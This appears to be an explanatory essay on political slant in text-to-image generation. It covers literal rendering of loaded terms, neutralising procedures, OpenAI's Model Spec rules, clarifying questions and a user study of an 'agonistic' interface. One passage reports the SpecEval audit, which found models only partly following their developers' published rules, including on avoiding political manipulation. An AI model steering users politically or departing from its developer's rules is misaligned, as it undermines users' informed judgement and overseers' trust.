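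## Drawing what the words say, or asking what the user means

Balanced depiction can add people and views that the user never mentioned. Literal rendering tries to avoid this by drawing the prompt's literal meaning and adding as little as possible. If a user asks for "a pro-life march", the generator draws the march and leaves out any counter-protest.

The main argument for this default is that the user chose the words, so any politics in the picture is the user's, much as a slogan on a sign belongs to the person who ordered it, not the sign painter. The developer doesn't have to decide how many sides an issue has, or how large a minority must be to appear. The default also serves both sides, because the generator applies the same rule to "illegal aliens" and "undocumented migrants". Users can predict what they will get and change it by adding words.

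These are good reasons to follow the details a user gives, but they don't help with the many details users leave out of prompts about contested issues.

### What a literal picture can show

Literal rendering works well when a loaded term describes something visible, as "pro-life march" and "pro-choice rally" do. A generator still has to choose the weather, the size of the crowd and people's expressions, but it can make the same choices for both, so that only the placards differ.

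The most literal picture of "gun control" would be a page of legislation, which few users want. Any scene with people in it adds something to the prompt. A padlocked pistol and a grieving mother add about equally to the prompt, so a rule of adding as little as possible gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The phrase "tax relief" implies that taxes are a burden, so a generator that follows the words will draw them as one. By the same rule, someone who types "tax giveaways to the rich" would get a banker carrying off sacks of money. The rule treats both users equally, and each gets a picture that favors the side whose phrase they used. That suits someone making a campaign leaflet, but not a pupil who knows the topic only by that phrase, and the prompt doesn't show which of them typed it.

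Metaphors are harder still, as the crowds mixed with water in Hart's "flood" pictures showed. People who say that migrants flooded into a town usually mean that many arrived in a short time. Drawing the verb literally produces the imagery that opponents of immigration use on purpose. Similarly, the left's phrase "war on women" usually refers to laws on abortion and contraception, but a literal picture of it would show soldiers attacking women.

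A better rule is to draw whatever the user would point to as an example. For "flood", that is many people arriving. The picture still shows the number as large, but the user did claim that.

### A procedure for "illegal aliens at the border"

Developers can instruct a prompt rewriter to stay literal, and some published instructions already come close. *Lens* (2026), a paper on a text-to-image model, tells the rewriter to keep the objects, attributes, actions and setting the user described, and to add details only where they make the picture concrete and coherent. It also forbids inventing "hidden facts, backstory, or ambiguous details".

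For "illegal aliens at the border", that ban would stop the rewriter from adding smugglers or handcuffs. But the rewriter would have to keep "illegal", because the user gave that attribute, and the word would reach the text encoder with all its associations. The rewriter in *SIDiffAgent* (2026) has similar instructions and must also maintain the prompt's atmosphere and mood. In a phrase such as "stopping the invasion", much of the slant is in the mood.

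A stricter procedure would have four steps.

The phrase refers to people who are crossing a national border without permission or have just done so. In an American conversation, "the border" normally means the one with Mexico.

"Illegal" reports a legal status and, for many speakers, also expresses disapproval. The rewriter could keep the fact and drop the disapproval by substituting "people crossing a border without authorisation". "Undocumented migrants at the border" should lead to the same description. If it doesn't, the rewriter has left in some of the speaker's judgement.

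**Fill each unspecified detail by a stated rule.** *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, a 2026 paper on when an assistant should question the user, has a simple rule for this. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tells the assistant to "fill in the most likely choice" for anything visually important that the user left out. That is sensible for a picture of a kitchen. For "illegal aliens", the choice that a model considers most likely may be the cliché that the procedure is supposed to avoid. A developer could use rules like these instead:

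| Detail | Stated rule | Result | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears | Match official figures on age, sex and families | A mix of adults and children | The figures miss people whom the authorities never met |
| Number | Use the smallest group that can show the mix | Eight people | It hides the scale of migration |
| Distance | Medium distance, eye level, visible faces | Recognisable individuals | It invites more sympathy than a distant view |
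| Barriers and guards | Draw the usual barrier, and guards only on request | A fence and no guards | The border looks unpoliced |
| Mood | Daylight, and faces intent on walking | Neither menace nor distress | It hides the dangers of the journey |

The image generator could include a note below the picture saying that it chose the number of people, the time of day and whether to show guards because the prompt didn't specify them, and that the user can change any of these.

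Every rule in the table could draw objections, some from one side and some from the other. But critics can argue about a published rule more easily than about an association hidden in training data, and the rules stay the same whichever side's term the user typed.

The procedure stops pictures from echoing the user's wording, but it may tilt them all toward one side. Suppose a generator that follows the words as they stand has slant scores of 0.44 for the right's term and −0.40 for the left's, and that with the procedure both terms score 0.10. The difference between the terms falls from 0.84 to zero, but the average rises from 0.02 to 0.10, so every user now gets pictures that lean slightly to the right. The developer can look for the cause by changing one rule at a time, perhaps starting with the rule about the fence.

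Users could fairly object that the generator has changed their words. American immigration law uses the term "alien" for non-citizens, and someone who types "illegal" may mainly want to convey that the law was broken. Replacing the phrase because opponents dislike it is a political act. It would be worse if the developer changed "illegal aliens" to "migrants" but left "climate justice" alone.

The developer can partly answer this objection by editing both sides' terms equally and telling users about the change. The edit is also only a default, so the generator should follow the request if the user repeats the phrase or explains that the picture is for a campaign. The generator should never alter words that the user wants printed in the picture, such as those on a placard.

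### Posters for a ballot measure

Some users make their side clear from the start. Suppose a city is voting on Measure 12, a limit on rent increases, and one resident asks for a "Yes" poster while another asks for a "No" poster. Leaving out a resident's position or adding the other side's would defeat the poster's purpose. Neutrality here means helping both residents equally and making their posters equally good. OpenAI's restriction on mass-produced campaign material doesn't change this for a resident who wants one poster.

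A generator can accept requests for both a "Yes" and a "No" poster and still do one of them badly, so counting refusals isn't enough to check for equal quality. The "Yes" poster might show a relieved family on their doorstep, while the "No" poster shows a landlord counting money, which is how the measure's supporters see their opponents. The generator might also put a line about considering both sides on only one poster.

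Each side's supporters are the best judges of whether they could use a poster. Suppose they accept 46 of 50 "Yes" posters and 38 of 50 "No" posters, or 92 and 76 percent. The standard error of the 16-point gap is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 50 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 50) = 0.07

or about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The "No" supporters might just be harder to please. To check, the tester could show each group some posters that professional designers made for its own campaign. If the "No" supporters reject more of those too, the gap is weaker evidence against the generator.

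A generator can help both sides equally without deceiving anyone. It can make either poster dramatic, but it should refuse to put a fake photograph of a real councillor on either.

### Published rules on political requests

OpenAI (2025) set out detailed rules on politics in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. When somebody asks about a moral or political question, the assistant should by default describe the significant views fairly and take no side. It should give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support" rather than equally. When a user asks for one side's case, such as an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys, the assistant should generally provide it. In creative work, the assistant shouldn't impose an objective point of view.

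The examples for these rules are written answers, and a request for a picture can fall under more than one rule. "An illustration of illegal aliens at the border" might be for a lesson or for the cover of a thriller. OpenAI told its models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics where an objective stance is appropriate, unless they are quoting or citing someone. That would support removing the judgment in "illegal aliens" for the lesson, while the rule on creative work would support keeping the phrase for the thriller.

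OpenAI's rule that its models must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda is also hard to apply to pictures. OpenAI listed "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a possible means of steering, but every picture emphasises some things and omits others. A selection with no agenda behind it wouldn't break the rule, so an accidental tilt from the training data would be allowed, as it would under neutrality of aim. OpenAI also counted refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda, which makes blanket refusal hard to defend under its own rules.

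The rule on targeted persuasion is stricter, and neither users nor outside developers can override it. Models may produce political content for a broad audience, but not content designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. For example, they may not produce a campaign ad that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party. A model could therefore make a "Yes" poster for the whole city, but not one designed to exploit the fears of elderly widows.

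Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override the even-handed default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and the person using the product may not know about the instruction. A landlords' association could likewise offer an illustration tool that always makes rent limits look disastrous. OpenAI set a higher standard for ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

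OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models must go "beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values, and that it wants them to remain faithful to human intent. Strictly literal rendering fits poorly with these aims, since what people intend often differs from what they type.

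According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the Model Spec covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. This context could help an image generator interpret a request from a teacher who has already mentioned a lesson on propaganda. It could also lead the generator to tailor its image of "gun control" to a user's remembered politics.

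The substance of the 2025 rules probably hasn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two updates in between, in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to the political rules. The August update clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter for a prompt such as "the stolen election".

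OpenAI's work on political bias in text also conflicts with literal rendering. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news report on one of the company's research papers, lists amplifying users' emotional political language among the behaviours OpenAI wants to stop. By that standard, a generator that drew a horde for "stopping the invasion" would be at fault even though it followed the words. Google's preference for balance in Gemini's answers resembles OpenAI's default.

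Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's. OpenAI's models were better at presenting varied political opinions than at avoiding political manipulation. These are old models, and the scores don't measure how image generators handle the same rules.

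Even perfect compliance with the Model Spec wouldn't satisfy everybody. When OpenAI compared people's preferences with rankings based on the spec, the two agreed about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly in a few kinds of content, including political content.

### Asking before drawing

The procedure for "illegal aliens at the border" starts from a referent, which "gun control" doesn't have. A generator could ask the user what they want. *AQuA* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions about existing pictures, distinguishes four responses that would also suit a request for a new one:

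- Answer directly, as with "a pro-life march".
- Resolve the ambiguity from context. If the user has been discussing background checks, the generator can draw one and say why.
- List two or three plausible readings, such as a background check, a bereaved family and a shooting range.
- Ask for clarification without guessing.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, an assistant has to decide whether to ask another question before making a picture. It is instructed to ask if anything that could matter to the user is still unclear. A language model plays the user. It has a complete description of the picture the user wants, and it reveals details only when the assistant asks about them.

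It is reasonable to assume that a customer ordering a birthday card has a picture in mind, but a pupil who types "gun control" may not. If the generator asks whether they would prefer a bereaved family or a shooting range, it may shape their view of the issue instead of discovering it. Asking whether the picture is for a lesson, an article or a campaign is less risky, because the question doesn't mention any side's imagery.

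OpenAI's 2025 rules set a useful limit on asking users what they mean. The assistant should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Likewise, an image generator that asks about purpose should use the answer only to decide what to draw, so someone who answers "a campaign" should still get their poster.

### An interface that shows competing readings

Shaw and colleagues tested offering several readings in their study of "agonistic image generation", for which they also built their imitation of Gemini. They criticise the assumption that a good generator shows people exactly what they intended, because an intention may rest on a stereotype, and a tool that fulfils it gives the user no reason to reconsider. But they also think hidden corrections, like those reported in Gemini, can seem patronising.

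Their alternative draws on the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe's theory of agonistic pluralism. Mouffe argues that a democracy can't eliminate struggles over meaning and should give them a productive outlet, where opponents treat each other as legitimate adversaries rather than enemies to destroy.

The interface looks for controversies about the subject of a prompt and presents them as different ways to draw it:

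1. GPT-3.5 identifies the main subject, and the system finds 50 Wikipedia pages related to it. GPT-4o narrows them down to 40 relevant ones.
2. The system ranks these pages by controversy and keeps the top 20. A page's controversy score is its total number of edits divided by its number of different editors. A page with 3,000 edits by 300 people scores 10, while one with 3,000 edits by 1,000 people scores 3. Earlier research had linked many edits by few editors to disputes.
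3. GPT-4o writes five mental images of the subject that an average person might have.
4. For each page, GPT-4o reads four sections and writes an interpretation that challenges those mental images. It cites its source and gives a reason in the form "you may assume…, but…".
5. The user sees the interpretations with small sample pictures. Opening one reveals the reason, and a button to accept it appears three seconds later. The user can then edit the description and generate full-sized pictures.

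The 29 participants were students at one American university, 21 of them undergraduates. Each chose a subject and spent about 45 minutes making a collage of ten pictures to represent it. They began with a plain generator, then tried to improve the collage with the other three interfaces: the agonistic interface, the imitation of Gemini and one that suggested more detailed versions of the prompt. The order of these three was assigned and varied between participants. All four interfaces used the same image model.

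After using each interface, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much it had made them rethink their mental picture, how much control it gave them and how appropriate its content was.

| Interface | Rethinking, all subjects | Rethinking, political subjects | Control | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 2.03 | 2.20 | 3.03 | 3.31 |
| Imitation of Gemini | 1.48 | 1.60 | 2.59 | 3.07 |
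| Detailed suggestions | 1.93 | 2.60 | 3.79 | 3.93 |
| Competing readings | 2.97 | 3.00 | 3.90 | 3.83 |

Competing readings led to the most rethinking, and participants felt more in control with them than with the plain generator. So an interface can lead people to question their assumptions without making them feel they have lost control, at least when they choose which reading to accept.

The researchers also classified participants' reasons for adding each picture to the collage. With the plain generator, 98 percent of the added pictures matched what the participant already intended, compared with 67 percent with competing readings. Another 11 percent of the pictures added with competing readings reminded participants of something they had forgotten, 19 percent widened their idea of the subject and 4 percent challenged it.

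One participant had imagined the signing of the Declaration of Independence as a group of white men around a table. After seeing an interpretation based on Haiti's declaration, they realised they had thought only of the American one. Another was making a collage about women's suffrage and hesitated to include women of colour, because many leading American suffragists had expressed racist views. They changed their mind after reading about suffrage organisations led by Black women. Both participants had an explanation to consider alongside the picture, whereas the imitation of Gemini provided none.

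The readings didn't always help. One participant said the interface would "sometimes hit a home run, sometimes wildly off track". Another was pleased to find a picture of a Sudanese Arab, then rejected it because it felt unfamiliar.

The advantage is less certain for politics. Only ten participants had political subjects, and their average ratings for competing readings and detailed suggestions differed by 0.4 points. Individual ratings varied by more than a point, so the difference could be due to chance. Shaw and colleagues also warn that participants may have responded to the novelty of the interface or tried to please the interviewers. The two lead researchers conducted the interviews and classified the answers themselves.

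The study measured reflection and didn't test whether the readings were politically fair. Participants chose "a Democrat" and "a Kamala supporter", but nobody chose "a Republican" or "a Trump supporter", although the researchers had suggested both. So we don't know whether the interface would challenge people's ideas of each party equally, or in equally flattering ways.

### The cost in time

Asking the user what they mean takes time, as does preparing several interpretations of a prompt. The first version of the agonistic interface made separate suggestions for every subject in a prompt. Shaw and colleagues found this too slow and expensive for their interviews, so they limited the suggestions to the main subject.

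OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models. If one percent of these concerned contested issues and users spent ten seconds answering a question about each, they would spend about 83,000 hours a week in total. That is a lot of time, but ten seconds is a short delay for a teacher who will show the picture to thirty pupils.

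A question can also save the user time. Let p be the probability that the first picture would be wrong, r the time needed to replace it, and q the time needed to answer the question. If the answer always leads to the right picture, asking saves time on average when

p × r > q

If answering a question takes the user ten seconds and replacing a wrong picture takes 40, asking first saves time when more than a quarter of first pictures would be wrong. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 cut image generation time by up to half. If replacing a picture took only 20 seconds, asking would save time only when more than half of first pictures would be wrong. Faster generators therefore make it more attractive to draw several interpretations of a request at once and let the user choose.

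This calculation counts a picture as wrong only if the user notices. A pupil who accepts a slanted picture saves ten seconds and never asks for another. A developer who judges clarifying questions by the time they save will therefore have the generator ask too few.

Some requests also come from software, with nobody available to answer questions. *Lens* tells its rewriter not to ask any. When the generator can't ask, it has to fill in the details by rule and can return a note with the picture.

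### How a menu of readings can be slanted

A menu of readings leaves things out just as a picture does. The agonistic interface has a particular weakness because GPT-4o generates a guess at what an average person imagines, then writes readings that contradict it. If the guess is that people picture gun owners as angry men in camouflage, the menu will favour sympathetic gun owners, while a guess that they picture a friendly hunter may lead to a menu that favours armed militias. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's own biases could also affect the readings.

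The wording of the options can favour one side too. A menu for "immigration" that offers "families seeking safety" and "lawbreakers at the fence" describes one group kindly and the other harshly. "People at a registration office" and "people crossing a border on foot" would be fairer. The number of options for each side matters as well. If three of the four favour one side, a user who picks at random will get that side's imagery three times out of four.

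A developer can test a menu much as it would test a set of pictures. A panel from both sides would judge each option, and the developer would calculate a slant score for the whole menu. Changing the order of the options between users would prevent the same reading from always coming first. The developer should also record which options people choose, since a balanced menu can still produce slanted pictures if one option has a much more attractive sample image.

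Clarifying questions can also burden one side more than the other. If a prompt that says "illegal aliens" leads to a question about what the user means, while one that says "undocumented migrants" produces a picture at once, only one side has to justify its vocabulary. Testers should compare how often each side's terms trigger a question, as they would with refusals.
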